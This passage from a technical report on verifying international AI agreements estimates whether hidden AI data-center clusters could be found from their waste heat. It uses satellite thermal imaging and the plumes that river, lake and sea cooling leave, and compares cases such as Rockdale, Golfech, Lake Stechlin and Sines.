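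SatVu's planned nine satellites would be able to image a site 10 to 20 times a day, according to SpaceNews' *SatVu to expand thermal imaging constellation with NATO-backed funds*. If coverage is proportional to the number of satellites, the two now in orbit could image it two to four times a day. That should be enough to detect a site that runs day and night for months, even under frequent cloud. But operators have to choose where to point the camera, and a satellite with 3.5-metre pixels covers far less ground in a pass than one with 100-metre pixels. SatVu's HotSat satellites are therefore better suited to inspecting a list of suspected sites than to searching a whole country.

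### Why water needs different wavelengths

Water vapour in the atmosphere absorbs part of the infrared light on its way up, so the sea looks colder from orbit than it is. The standard remedy is to measure at two wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres. Vapour absorbs more at the second, and the gap between the two readings reveals how much light has gone missing:

surface temperature ≈ T₁₁ + a × (T₁₁ − T₁₂) + b

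T₁₁ and T₁₂ are the apparent temperatures at the two wavelengths, and researchers fit the constants a and b to measurements from ships and buoys. If T₁₁ is 17.0 °C, T₁₂ is 16.2 °C and a is 2, the correction adds 1.6 °C.

The HotSat cameras cannot do this. SatVu (2026) describes HotSat-2's sensors as mid-wave infrared, and Teague and colleagues put the band at roughly 3.7 to 5 micrometres. They note that sensors with the right pair of channels, such as VIIRS, MODIS and the one on Europe's Sentinel-3 satellites, have much coarser resolution.

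| Sensor | Thermal pixel | Waveband | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | about 3.7–5 µm | machinery, roofs, sharp local contrasts |
| Landsat 8 | 100 m | near 11 and 12 µm | fields, large outfalls |
| VIIRS, MODIS, Sentinel-3 | roughly 1 km | near 11 and 12 µm | sea temperature over wide areas |

The newest of the coarse sensors is on Sentinel-3C, which reached orbit on September 15, 2026, according to ESA's *FLEX and Sentinel-3C launched* (2026).

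Teague and colleagues conclude that HotSat-2 does not close the gap for underwater sites. That seems right for a cluster on the seabed, whose heat reaches the surface thinly spread, if at all. Their objection is weaker for a discharge at the surface. A verifier looking for a *thermal plume*, a body of water warmed by discharged heat, only needs to see that the water downstream of a pipe is warmer than the water upstream, and doesn't need the river's exact temperature. The same air lies over both stretches of water, so most of the error cancels. The remaining limits are the camera's sensitivity and, by day, the sunlight that water reflects in the mid-wave band.

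### What the Rockdale image showed

The best public image of computing heat seen from orbit shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, its operator's main site. SatVu (2025) released the 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image in December 2025. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards each had a distinct thermal signature, and an analyst could tell which parts of the campus were running.

SatVu promoted the image as near-real-time, but it most likely dates from 2023, before HotSat-1 failed, according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu did not name the facility. According to the article, it is probably Riot Platforms' mine in Rockdale, which uses 700 MW, three and a half times the standard case.

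So the image shows that a thermal camera can track activity inside a very large, publicly known site with ordinary outdoor equipment. SatVu published no estimate of the site's power to compare with the real figure. Most of what the image shows is chillers, so it isn't direct evidence about a site without outdoor equipment, except for the transformers. A hidden cluster on the same scale would also need transformers, which turn about 1% of the power passing through them into heat. In the standard case that would be about 2 MW, a small amount but concentrated in a few pieces of equipment.

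HotSat-2's first images are closer to the task a verifier would face. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), an image taken on April 25, 2026, showed that the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba was active two days before the government announced that it had begun refining domestic crude. Another image, taken at night, showed the Gorgon gas plant in Australia running at half capacity. The Cuban refinery was an easy target because its location was known and furnaces run at hundreds of degrees, whereas the coolant leaving an AI rack reaches about 55 °C.

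### The dispute over data heat islands

In 2026 two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether data centers warm the land around them enough for a coarse satellite sensor to notice. If data centers do, a verifier could search whole countries for them with free data.

Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used temperatures from MODIS, a sensor on two NASA satellites, for the years 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500 metres. They took a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, where other sources of heat would confuse the result. Removing outliers and poor data left 6,733 data points. For each site they then compared the month when it opened with the months before:

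increase = mean temperature in the opening month − mean temperature over the previous k months

After the effect of the seasons was removed, the average temperature increase was 2.07 °C with k set to 60 months, and individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average stayed between 2.03 and 2.12 °C for values of k from 12 to 120 months. The warming faded with distance but still averaged 1 °C at 4.5 km and was detectable out to 10 km. About 343 million people live within 10 km of the sites.

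The Uptime Institute, an industry body, observes that the analysis implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from cooling systems. A rough energy balance casts doubt on that attribution. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 square kilometres, and keeping it 1 °C warmer would take about 340 MW to offset radiation alone, before the wind carries off any heat. Thousands of sites would have to average that output. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023. Even if that is an undercount, as its authors suspected, most of the 8,472 sites must be far too small to produce that much heat.

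The regional examples are even harder to believe. Marinoni and colleagues suggest that data centers could help explain an unusual warming of about 2 °C in Aragon, Spain. By the same arithmetic, warming all of Aragon's roughly 48,000 square kilometres by 2 °C would take about 500 GW, well over ten times Spain's total electricity use.

The pattern of the results doesn't look like waste heat either. Most of the increases fell between 1.5 and 2.4 °C, although the power of data centers varies more than a hundredfold. The rise also came all at once in the month of opening. Operators fill a new site with servers over months or years, so its heat should grow gradually.

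In November a study in *Environmental Research Letters* tested the claim with a better design. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarises it for the journal's publisher. A team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation used 13 years of thermal images to study 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. The team compared them with control sites without data centers, and analysed day and night separately.

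| | Marinoni and colleagues | The Tokyo study |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 6,733 data points worldwide | 12, in one hub |
| Comparison | each site before and after opening | before and after, plus control sites |
| By day | not reported separately | cooling of 1.8 to 2.2 °C |
| At night | not reported separately | negligible change over the buildings |
| Over several kilometres | warming of 1 °C at 4.5 km, traceable to 10 km | under 0.3 °C at night |

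The land cooled by day because the new roofs reflect more sunlight than the cropland or open fields they replaced. Waste heat should be easiest to see at night, but there was almost none over the buildings. In tests in dry and continental climates, the ground warmed at night during construction, before anyone had installed a server. Warehouses and similar developments cause the same warming.

Jing's team also calculated that increases as large and widespread as those in the earlier paper would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release. The rough balance above gives a similar answer, since 340 MW is about 7 to 34 times what a site of 10 to 50 MW would release.

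Twelve sites around one humid city can't rule out a stronger effect elsewhere, and Harper reports air warming of up to 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated exhaust vents in dry climates. Still, the Tokyo study has controls that the larger study lacks, and its result agrees with the conservation of energy. Marinoni and colleagues probably measured a real change in the land surface in some places, but any large building would have caused the same change.

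Searching coarse thermal data for a warm district is therefore unlikely to reveal a data center. By day, a large new site with a bright roof may even look colder than its surroundings. This is consistent with the Rockdale image, because a chiller a few metres across can be many degrees warmer than the roof beside it while barely changing the average over a 500-metre pixel.

### How much verifiers can expect from infrared

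Proposals for AI agreements tend to treat satellites as a natural way to find hidden sites. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes a data center's thermal signature among the things a state could look for with *national technical means*, its own satellites and other remote sensors, which need no permission from the other side. Scher and Thiergart also list infrared imaging. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found satellite surveillance in six. They also found that the proposals do not examine whether their measures would keep working as the clusters that matter get smaller.

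They are more pessimistic themselves, rating satellites as only partly effective at detecting actively concealed sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000. They do not rule out hidden sites between those sizes, though they call hiding a cluster of 100,000 difficult. Teague and colleagues also lean toward pessimism. They think disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be an easier way to cheat than putting it under water, though it might be easier to detect once running.

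The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they are partly discussing different evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual and infrared satellites as one category. They base their argument that satellites work above 10 MW on how the cooling equipment looks and on Clymer's classifier, which sorts photographs. They do not calculate how warm a concealed site would appear, or to which sensor, and they acknowledge that active concealment needs more research. The optimists have not calculated this either. Naming infrared as a method does not establish how large the temperature difference would be or how large an area it would cover, both of which depend on the heat sink.

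Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, which fits 2024 hardware. But cooling equipment and warm surfaces indicate how much power a site uses rather than its computing capacity. If a satellite's detection limit stays at 10 MW, a site just below it could hold around 42,000 H100-equivalents at the computing capacity per megawatt projected for Omaha's fifth building. The standard case, with about 140,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present average, is already above the range in dispute.

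Aircraft could detect waste heat better than satellites because they fly lower, which gives smaller pixels and a view from the side, so dilution matters less. But a state can refuse overflight, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the states most able to run a large hidden cluster are also the most able to keep aircraft out.

### Why a warm spot is not yet a data center

Even when a verifier clearly detects a warm spot, several kinds of facility could have caused it. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories all use large amounts of power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. The sites average 75 MW and the largest reach 500 MW, which means many of them release as much heat as a large AI cluster.

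These look-alikes matter because hidden clusters are rare. Suppose a country has 20,000 large industrial sites and one hidden cluster, and a thermal search always flags the cluster but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other sites. The verifier then has 401 suspects, 400 of them innocent. The verifier could study that many sites more closely with 3.5-metre images, but the list alone would not justify accusing a state of cheating.

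Temperature can rule out some candidates. Coolant leaves the racks at no more than about 55 °C, so a surface that stays much hotter than that through the night is not heated by a chip-cooling loop. It might be a furnace or the exhaust of a power plant, though that plant could be supplying a data center next door. Timing also helps, because a cluster in the middle of a training run gives off nearly the same heat at noon, at midnight and on Sundays, while a factory with shifts does not. Anything that warms up only in winter is probably a heating system.

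A Bitcoin mine passes both tests. Its chips run day and night at temperatures similar to those in an AI data center, and it has the same kind of substation. The Rockdale image would look much the same if the chips were training a language model. To tell the two apart, a verifier needs evidence about the chips themselves, from sales records, an informant or an on-site inspection.

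## Discharging the heat into a river or lake

A cluster cooled by a river needs one pipe for cold water coming in and another for warm water going out. Power stations have long shed heat this way, often ten times as much as the standard case. Engineers call the method *once-through cooling* because each litre of water passes through the plant once and then returns to the river.

### From the intake to the outfall

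*Lake water to cool supercomputers* (2015), a fact sheet from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, describes a working example. Water enters through strainers more than 40 metres down in Lake Lugano, where it is about 6 °C. Pumps on the shore push it through a pipe 80 centimetres wide to the computing centre, 2.8 km away and 30 metres higher. There it passes through heat exchangers the size of a person, which cool a separate loop of water that runs to the computers. At 16 to 17 °C, the lake water is still cool enough for a second set of equipment that tolerates higher temperatures. It then runs through a basin that steadies the flow, and flows back down to the lake. The returning water may not exceed 25 °C, so a funnel mixes in cold water if necessary.

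The standard case needs the same parts on a larger scale. The centre's share of the flow is 0.46 cubic metres per second, while removing 200 MW takes 4.8 cubic metres per second if the water warms by 10 °C. At two metres per second, that flow would fill a pipe about 1.75 metres across. A smaller flow would allow narrower pipes, but the water would leave the outfall hotter and the river would end up just as warm.

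### The electricity for pumping

The pumps are the main running cost:

pump power = ρ × g × flow × head ÷ efficiency

ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre) and g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). The head is the height the pumps lift the water, plus an allowance for friction in the pipes. With a head of 20 metres and pumps that are 75 percent efficient, 4.8 cubic metres per second takes about 1.3 MW. A head of 100 metres takes about 6 MW.

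Even the larger figure is only 3 percent of the facility's 200 MW, whereas a chiller with a COP of 5 would use 40 MW. River water should rarely need chilling. EDF's *Bilan des réponses écosystémiques observées sur le parc en situation de canicule* (2026), a review by France's state-owned electricity company, lists the warmest water that reached four of its riverside nuclear plants in nine hot summers since 2003. The highest daily average was 29.6 °C, well below the roughly 37 °C that a Rubin cluster could use directly.

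Actual consumption in Lugano is lower still. Water returning to the lake drives small turbines that generate 200 megawatt-hours a year, more than 30 percent of the pumping station's needs, according to Sciena's *At CSCS, energy efficiency is a key priority, even at high performance*. The station must therefore use less than 670 megawatt-hours a year, under 2 percent of the 37,000 that the whole centre used in 2021.

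### How much a river warms

Once the discharge has mixed with the whole river, the heat balance gives the temperature rise. For 200 MW it simplifies to

mixed rise in °C ≈ 48 ÷ river flow in cubic metres per second

A river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second warms by about 0.5 °C, and one flowing at 1,000 by about 0.05 °C. But a river's flow varies greatly over the year. The table applies the formula to the flows that EDF gives for its four sites. The dry month is the lowest monthly flow expected about once in five years, and the dry spell is the lowest three-day flow expected about once in ten years.

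| River and plant | Average flow | Dry month | Dry spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garonne at Golfech | 382 m³/s: 0.12 °C | 73 m³/s: 0.65 °C | 45 m³/s: 1.1 °C |
| Rhône at Bugey | 470 m³/s: 0.10 °C | 208 m³/s: 0.23 °C | 143 m³/s: 0.33 °C |
| Rhône at Saint-Alban | 1,015 m³/s: 0.05 °C | 355 m³/s: 0.13 °C | 232 m³/s: 0.21 °C |
| Rhône at Tricastin | 1,243 m³/s: 0.04 °C | 495 m³/s: 0.10 °C | 328 m³/s: 0.15 °C |

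In a severe dry spell, the same cluster on the Garonne would warm the river almost nine times as much as at average flow, and would draw more than a tenth of the river through its pipes. A verifier who can choose when to measure should therefore do so in the driest weeks of the year.

### The plume near the outfall

The water leaving the outfall is still 10 °C warmer than the water at the intake, and it cools mainly by mixing:

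plume rise = 10 °C × discharge flow ÷ (discharge flow + river water mixed in)

To cool to 1 °C above the river's temperature, the 4.8 cubic metres per second of warm water must mix with nine times as much river water, about 43 cubic metres per second. That is a small part of the lower Rhône's flow, so a narrow warm band would form and most of the surface would look normal. In a dry spell, it is nearly all of the Garonne's flow.

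The Golfech plant on the Garonne produces a plume of roughly the size considered here. Its two reactors send most of their heat into the air through cooling towers and the rest into the river through six outlets spread across the riverbed. EDF flew thermal cameras over the river on several summer days and also calculated how much the discharge warmed the river after mixing. That temperature rise and the river's flow give the approximate heat discharged.

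| Flight | River flow | Mixed rise | Implied heat | What EDF saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | 47 m³/s | 0.75 °C | about 150 MW | nearly uniform temperature by 800 m |
| July 2019 | 93 m³/s | 0.2 °C | about 80 MW | no significant effect beyond a few hundred metres |
| July 2015 | 71 m³/s | 0.1 °C | about 30 MW | a band 0.8 °C warmer than the far bank at about 300 m |
| July 2022 | 66 m³/s | 0.06 °C | about 17 MW | about 1.5 °C just below the outlets |

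The 2006 flight comes closest to the standard case. Water entered the plant at 23.1 °C and left the outlets at 28.3 °C. It had cooled to 26.4 °C after 200 metres, and at 800 metres the river was close to 24 °C from bank to bank. The standard case releases a third more heat, with a larger initial temperature rise, so its plume would start hotter and reach somewhat further. A camera with 3.5-metre pixels ought to detect the first few hundred metres. A 100-metre pixel would also cover much of the bank. By 800 metres, there would be little contrast left for any satellite to detect.

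Rivers also have natural warm patches. During the 2015 flight, shallow water over a bank of sediment upstream of the outlets measured 26 to 29 °C, as warm as much of the plume. In 2022, weed beds elsewhere in the river were at least as warm, relative to their surroundings, as the plume. An analyst who did not know about the outlets could easily have mistaken one of these patches for the discharge.

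An outfall at the riverbank leaves a much longer trace. Bugey discharges into the Rhône from its right bank, and two of its four reactors have no cooling towers. In August 2009, with one of those two running, the river's temperature rise after mixing was 1.1 °C, which implies about 2,000 MW of heat. The warm water stayed along the right bank for several kilometres, until a tributary joined and mixed it in. Just below the outfall, EDF measured up to 32.4 °C where the average across the river was 24.8 °C. Five kilometres downstream, the warmest water was still more than 3 °C above the average. The standard case would release a tenth of that heat, so its warm band should be much narrower or cooler. In thermal infrared images of the whole French Rhône, Wawrzyniak could see Bugey, Saint-Alban and Tricastin each warming the river.

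Depth also affects what a thermal camera can detect. In a shallow, fast river, the discharge mixes from top to bottom almost at once, as it did at Bugey. In deep, slow water, the discharge floats because warm water is lighter, and it keeps its thermal contrast at the surface. If the outfall itself is deep, the rising plume draws in cold water and reaches the surface diluted.

In a cold winter, missing ice may be easier to see than warm water. Open water just above freezing, under air at −10 °C, loses at least 150 watts per square metre by the heat-loss equation used earlier for warm ground. At that rate, 200 MW could keep about 1.3 square kilometres open, or 13 km of a river 100 metres wide. Evaporation would reduce the area somewhat. Ordinary photographs would show the gap in the ice, as would radar, which also works through cloud. Rapids, dams and sewage works also keep water open, so an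 analyst would need to compare the gap with winters before the suspected site existed. A very large river might have thinner ice over a longer stretch instead of a gap.

### Why lakes are different

A river carries heat away, but a lake with little outflow can lose it only through the surface. The lake warms until that loss equals the heat coming in:

long-run rise = heat load ÷ (h × lake area)

Evaporation makes h larger over water than over dry ground, at perhaps 30 watts per square metre per degree. At that value, the standard case would warm a 4-square-kilometre lake by about 1.7 °C on average and a 160-square-kilometre lake by about 0.04 °C.

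Lake Stechlin in Germany is an almost exact test of the smaller size. East Germany's first nuclear power plant discharged its cooling water there from 1966 to 1990. IGB's *Lake Stechlinsee*, by the institute that studies the lake, gives the flow as almost 300 million litres a day, returned about 10 °C warmer. ILEC's *Lake Stechlin*, an entry in a world database of lakes, gives 400 million litres a day. At 10 °C of warming, the two flows imply 145 and 194 MW of heat entering a lake of 4.3 square kilometres. A map in the same database, ILEC's *Mean increase of surface water temperature by thermal discharge*, shows that the whole mapped surface warmed, by 1.1 to 10.0 °C. A lake that size covers more than 400 of Landsat's thermal pixels, so a small lake is probably the easiest freshwater sink for a verifier to find.

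The lake holds 97 million cubic metres of water, so 200 MW of waste heat would warm all of it by 1 °C in about 23 days if none of the heat escaped.

A river running through a lake can carry away much of the heat. *Physical effects of thermal pollution in lakes* (Råman Vinnå, Wüest and Bouffard, 2017) models Lake Biel in Switzerland, which received about 700 MW from the Mühleberg nuclear plant upstream. The river replaces the lake's water about every 58 days and carried off about 60 percent of the heat. The lake warmed by 0.3 °C on average and by up to 3.4 °C in places. If warming scales with the heat discharged, the standard case would warm the lake by less than 0.1 °C on average and by about 1 °C at the worst spot. The researchers equate 0.3 °C with a decade of climate warming in the region's surface waters, so a trend in the lake's average temperature would be poor evidence of a hidden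 site.

A plant that draws water from deep in a lake can discharge it colder than the surface in summer and warmer in winter. At Stechlin, by ILEC's figures, the water 30 metres down is 5.1 °C in July, while the surface is 18.7 °C. A plant that warmed this deep water by 10 °C would return it at about 15 °C. In February the same plant would return water at 13 °C to a surface at 1.9 °C. A thermal image from midsummer could therefore show a cold patch or nothing, while one from late winter would show a strong warm plume.

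Water is densest at 4 °C, so when a warm discharge mixes with water colder than that in winter, the mixture can sink and carry heat away from the surface. Kirillin, Shatwell and Kasprzak (2013), in *Consequences of thermal pollution from a nuclear plant on lake temperature*, analysed 50 years of measurements from Lake Stechlin. They found strong vertical mixing in winter while the nuclear plant ran, which made the deep water significantly warmer. Heat added in summer escaped fairly quickly into the air.

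### Data centers on lake water

Cooling computers with lake water is established technology, though at a smaller scale than the standard case. The Lugano system can cool 14 MW of supercomputers on its first circuit and 7 MW of other machines on its second, which together is about a tenth of the standard case. CSCS now has an 11 MW power supply, expandable to 25 MW. PSI's *Merlin-7* reports that its main machine, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia processors, so the lake already cools a sizeable AI cluster.

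China has larger sites. *Lake water tames data center heat* (Li and He, 2026) describes a data center near Dongjiang Lake in Hunan with over 3,800 racks. It draws water at 8 to 13 °C and returns it to the river downstream 2 to 5 °C warmer, and operators say they run without chillers 99 percent of the time. At an assumed 5 kW per rack, the racks would give off about 19 MW of heat. By 2022, the surrounding industrial park had attracted three data centers with 24,800 racks (People's Government of Hunan Province, *Dongjiang Lake Big Data Industrial Park Under Construction*, 2022). If all of them filled up and used the lake, they would give off 124 MW at the same assumed power per rack. Alibaba's cloud company opened a data center on another Chinese lake in 2015 and expected free cooling for 90 percent of the year (Fortune, 2015).

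Toronto's water cooling system is the closest to the required size, although it serves a city centre. In *Deep Lake Water Cooling*, a presentation for the operator Enwave, Salibe says a new intake in Lake Ontario adds 46,000 gallons per minute (2.9 cubic metres per second) and about 26,000 tons of refrigeration (91 MW). Enwave says the expansion raised capacity by 60 percent, which would put the whole system at around 240 MW. The system cools more than 100 buildings, including data centers, and reaches that load only on hot days. Still, it shows that pipes, pumps and heat exchangers for 200 MW can be built with ordinary municipal engineering.

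A site beside a lake does not necessarily use the lake for cooling. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) covers an AI campus at a former coal plant, also on Lake Ontario, with 100 MW of computers and plans for 436 MW. Epoch AI estimates the campus's power partly from its cooling equipment, as it does at Omaha.

### Summer limits and the French reactors

Hot weather can interrupt the use of rivers as a heat sink, as it did at French nuclear reactors in 2026. On July 13, EDF had three reactors shut down and expected to reduce power at up to seven more (Euronews, *France shuts down nuclear reactors as heatwave intensifies*, 2026). On August 11, it stopped a reactor at Bugey because it expected the Rhône to reach 26 °C the next day (Lyon Mag, *Quand le Rhône devient trop chaud pour le nucléaire*, 2026). The cuts exceeded 5 GW that month (Industrial Info Resources, *France Cuts Over 5 GW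 of Nuclear Capacity*).

The Garonne and the Rhône were too warm, while the Moselle at Cattenom and the Meuse at Chooz had too little water, according to *Climat* (2026), a statement by the energy workers' union FNME-CGT. Cattenom and Chooz have cooling towers, which evaporate part of the water they take. A once-through plant returns all the water it takes, so low flow affects it mainly by increasing the river's temperature rise after the discharge has mixed in, unless the water level falls below the intake.

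The reactors could physically have kept running, but the temperature cuts were made because environmental rules require operators to avoid discharging too much hot water into rivers that are already warm (CP24's *France heatwave 2026* (2026)). ASNR's *Rejets thermiques des centrales nucléaires pendant les périodes estivales* (2025), a note by the French nuclear regulator, lists the limits for each plant. The table compares the normal summer limits with the highest water temperatures EDF has recorded upstream.

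| Plant | Largest permitted rise | Warmest permitted water downstream | Warmest daily average upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugey | 5 °C | 26 °C | 25.9 °C |
| Saint-Alban | 3 °C | 28 °C | 26.9 °C |
| Tricastin | 4 or 6 °C, depending on flow | 28 °C | 26.4 °C |
| Golfech | 1.25 °C | 28 °C | 29.6 °C |

The heat a plant may discharge equals the river's flow times the water's heat capacity times either the permitted temperature rise or the gap between the river's upstream temperature and the permitted maximum, whichever is smaller. EnergyMarketPrice (2025) calculates that Bugey's limits allow 3.14 GW when the Rhône is at 21 °C and flows at 150 cubic metres per second. The two reactors there without cooling towers reject about 3.8 GW at full power, so they would have to reduce their output. The standard case would use a sixteenth of the allowance. At the same flow, it would exceed Bugey's summer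 limits only if the river upstream were warmer than about 25.7 °C, which has happened in few of the hot summers on record. The Garonne has exceeded its temperature limit upstream of Golfech, and an operator there could then legally discharge no heat.

A government can also waive the limits. In summer 2022, when gas was short after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, France's regulator relaxed them at five plants. Four used the exemption, for a combined 24 days, and ASNR reports no fish deaths. A state that valued a secret cluster as highly as France valued electricity that year would be unlikely to shut it down for a warm week. The French cuts are therefore good evidence about the law and very large heat loads, but weak evidence that a river could not carry away 200 MW of heat.

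Dirt is a more persistent problem. Leaves and silt clog the screens, and bacteria and mussels grow inside pipes and heat exchangers, where even a thin layer slows heat transfer and widens the approach temperature. Liquid-cooled hardware can tolerate some of this, since a river at 25 °C leaves a 12 °C margin. But operators have to clean the equipment regularly, and those at Dongjiang switch to chillers when floods make the lake water unsuitable.

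### What else a verifier could find

The intake and outfall are easier to detect during construction than afterwards. In Lugano the pumping station lies under a public park, and a trapdoor is the only sign of it. Builders had to lay the pipe across 2.8 km of city and under a river twice. Work on pipes twice as wide would show in archived satellite images as trenches, dredging or a temporary dam at the bank. A finished intake at this scale still has large underwater screens, which sonar can find if a boat can reach the site.

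Water-temperature records may reveal the heat without any camera. EDF, for example, measures the Garonne continuously at Golfech's intake, at the outlets and about 6 km downstream. Suppose the difference between two such stations varies naturally by 0.5 °C from day to day. Averaging over many days shrinks that error, just as averaging over pixels does. A verifier who wants the signal to be three times the error needs ten days to confirm a rise of 0.48 °C, but almost three years to confirm one of 0.048 °C, by which time the sensors may have drifted. The verifier also needs records from before the site opened, because two stretches of river rarely have the same temperature even without added heat.

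Those stations normally belong to the state under suspicion, but if the river crosses a border, the neighbour downstream can measure it freely. EPFL (2017), the Swiss university behind the Lake Biel study, estimated that 150 of Mühleberg's 700 MW travelled 350 km beyond the lake, and suggested that the change might be noticeable in southern Germany. That seems optimistic, because 150 MW warms a river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres per second by only 0.04 °C. The same fraction of the standard case would warm it by 0.01 °C. Border stations could therefore help only on smaller rivers or close to the site.

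Permits may also provide a record, because an American data center that discharges warm water into a river needs a federal permit, with monitoring and reports. But *Data Center Cooling Water Discharge* (Kim, 2026) finds that some companies avoid this by sending their water to municipal treatment works, and that most discharge practices remain confidential. The standard case would discharge 4.8 cubic metres per second, roughly the sewage of a million people or more, which is too much for municipal works almost anywhere. A government hiding its own cluster would presumably publish no permit, so a large outfall without a published permit would be worth investigating.

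Warm discharge also affects living things, most clearly in lakes. While the plant at Stechlin ran, the spring growth of floating algae began nearly six weeks early and stopped whenever the cooling water did. In the basin that received the water, the annual production of bottom-dwelling animals almost quadrupled, according to ILEC. The evidence from rivers is much weaker. After the 2022 heatwave, EDF found fewer young fish downstream of Saint-Alban than upstream, but could not attribute this to the plant with certainty, and the difference disappeared the following year.

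A verifier who finds a plume still has to compare its heat with the heat expected from known facilities upstream, as with any other warm spot.

### After the cluster shuts down

A river carries away the evidence quickly. If the pumps stopped, water flowing at half a metre per second would clear the 800 metres of a Golfech-sized plume in under half an hour. The smaller temperature rise left after the discharge mixes with the rest of the river fades downstream. In EDF's model of the Garonne during the 2003 heatwave, 55 percent of this rise remains after 15 km and 20 percent after 40 km. At the same flow speed, the last of the warm water would pass the 40 km mark within a day. A state with a day's warning of an inspection could therefore return the river to its natural temperature, but only by halting the computing.

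Open water would freeze over again within days in hard frost, but a lake would take longer to lose the extra heat. At the loss rate assumed above, a mixed surface layer 6 metres deep would lose about two thirds of its extra warmth in ten days. Kirillin and colleagues found that winter heat that reaches deep water stays there until the following winter. A string of thermometers lowered into the lake could still detect it months after the surface looked normal.

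The biological changes can last for decades, which makes them hard to date. In 2007, seventeen years after the Stechlin plant closed, a researcher named Casper told IPS that the lake would probably never recover, because global warming was now sustaining the changes the plant had started.

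## Discharging the heat into the sea

A coastal site avoids the dry spells that limit river cooling. Seawater carries nearly as much heat as fresh water, about 4.0 megajoules per cubic metre for each degree, so removing 200 MW takes 5 cubic metres per second if the water warms by 10 °C. The sea is rarely too warm. Even the Persian Gulf, at about 36 °C in late summer, stays just below the 37 °C at which a Rubin cluster would start to need chillers.

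An operator can pipe seawater to computers on land or put the computers in sealed vessels on the seabed. Companies have tried seabed vessels only at about a hundredth of the scale of the standard case.

### Seawater piped to a site on land

The largest project of this kind is a campus at Sines, on the Portuguese coast. According to *Delivering Europe’s largest and most sustainable data center*, a page by its designer, Jacobs, the first building runs 33 MW of computers and the full campus will run 1.2 GW by 2030. At the design PUE of 1.1, a 200 MW supply would leave 182 MW for computers, compared with 167 MW in the standard case.

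The cooling circuit is once-through, as already described for lakes and rivers. The developer's monitoring plan, Start Campus' *Relatório de Conformidade Ambiental do Projeto de Execução* (2024), allows for a flow of up to 16.85 cubic metres per second, returned to the sea 8.5 °C warmer. That flow would carry about 570 MW of heat, close to the 545 MW that the 495 MW of computers then planned would give off at a PUE of 1.1. The standard case would need about a third of that flow.

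The campus at Sines reuses the intake and outfall channels of a coal-fired power station that closed in 2021. *Modelling the thermal effluent of a near coast power plant (Sines, Portugal)* (Salgueiro, de Pablo and colleagues, 2015) gives the station's average flow as 40 cubic metres per second, warmed by 10 °C. That flow carried 1,600 MW of heat into the sea, eight times the standard case.

Sines still has visible cooling plant despite its seawater system. Techzine's *Start Campus and Schneider Electric build a sustainable 1.2GW data center* describes a visit to the first building, when the seawater system was unfinished and cooling towers were rejecting the heat. The operator keeps those towers as a backup. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) still lists a cooling tower and air-cooled chillers. Without a backup, a site would have to stop computing whenever its seawater supply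 failed.

Google's data center at Hamina in Finland has used seawater cooling for 15 years. The water arrives through a tunnel that a paper mill built in the 1950s, and the site has no chillers, according to The Register (2011). Before the water returns to the sea, a "tempering building" mixes it with fresh seawater to cool it. Google told DatacenterDynamics that the rules did not require this step.

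Tempering lowers the discharge temperature without removing any heat. At 2 °C above the sea, the standard case would need a flow of 25 cubic metres per second. An analyst who measured an outfall's temperature but not its flow could therefore badly underestimate the heat it carries. Kshetri (2026), in *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, reports that the first building at Sines returns seawater about 1 °C warmer. That would take roughly 9 cubic metres per second for a 33 MW building, so the 1 °C more likely describes the water after some mixing.

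### Corrosion, fouling and construction

Salt water corrodes ordinary steel, so the heat exchangers at Sines have titanium plates. Filters protect the plates from debris, and at Hamina the water passes through four sets of strainers. Sines has five seawater pumps but runs only three at a time, which lets staff service the others without stopping the flow.

Marine organisms foul the equipment too, so Start Campus adds sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, as the water enters. Portuguese rules cap free chlorine in the discharge at 0.5 milligrams per litre. At that limit, the standard case would release about 250 kilograms of chlorine a day. A verifier could test for chlorine near the outfall, but it breaks down quickly and coastal power stations use it too.

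This equipment needs buildings. Agência Portuguesa do Ambiente's *Parecer da Comissão de Avaliação* (2024), the environment agency's opinion on the 495 MW design, describes a new intake and filtration structure measuring 52 by 62 metres and 30 metres deep. The design also includes about 2.3 km of seawater tunnels, a pumping station, a heat exchanger building and an 800-square-metre chlorination plant. The developer planned all this even though the old power station had left an intake basin and discharge channels. The standard case would need less, but a pit on that scale stays open for months and would show clearly in satellite images.

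### The plume from a coastal outfall

Warm water from a shore outfall floats on the colder sea, as it does in a deep, slow river. Salgueiro and colleagues simulated the coal station's plume for August and October 2013, running the model with and without the discharge. In the simulations, the discharge warmed the surface by 10 °C near the outlet and by 2 °C about 2 km away. The plume's direction depended mostly on the wind. A north wind stretched it along the coast, and a south wind pushed it back towards the station's intake, 400 metres from the outfall, so the station drew in water it had already warmed.

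The model matched surface temperatures at a nearby buoy to within about 0.2 °C but overestimated them by about 1 °C close to the outlet. If the warmed area shrinks in proportion to the heat, the 2 °C zone of the standard case would reach about 700 metres from the outfall. That distance spans about seven of Landsat's thermal pixels, so an analyst should be able to see the zone on a clear day.

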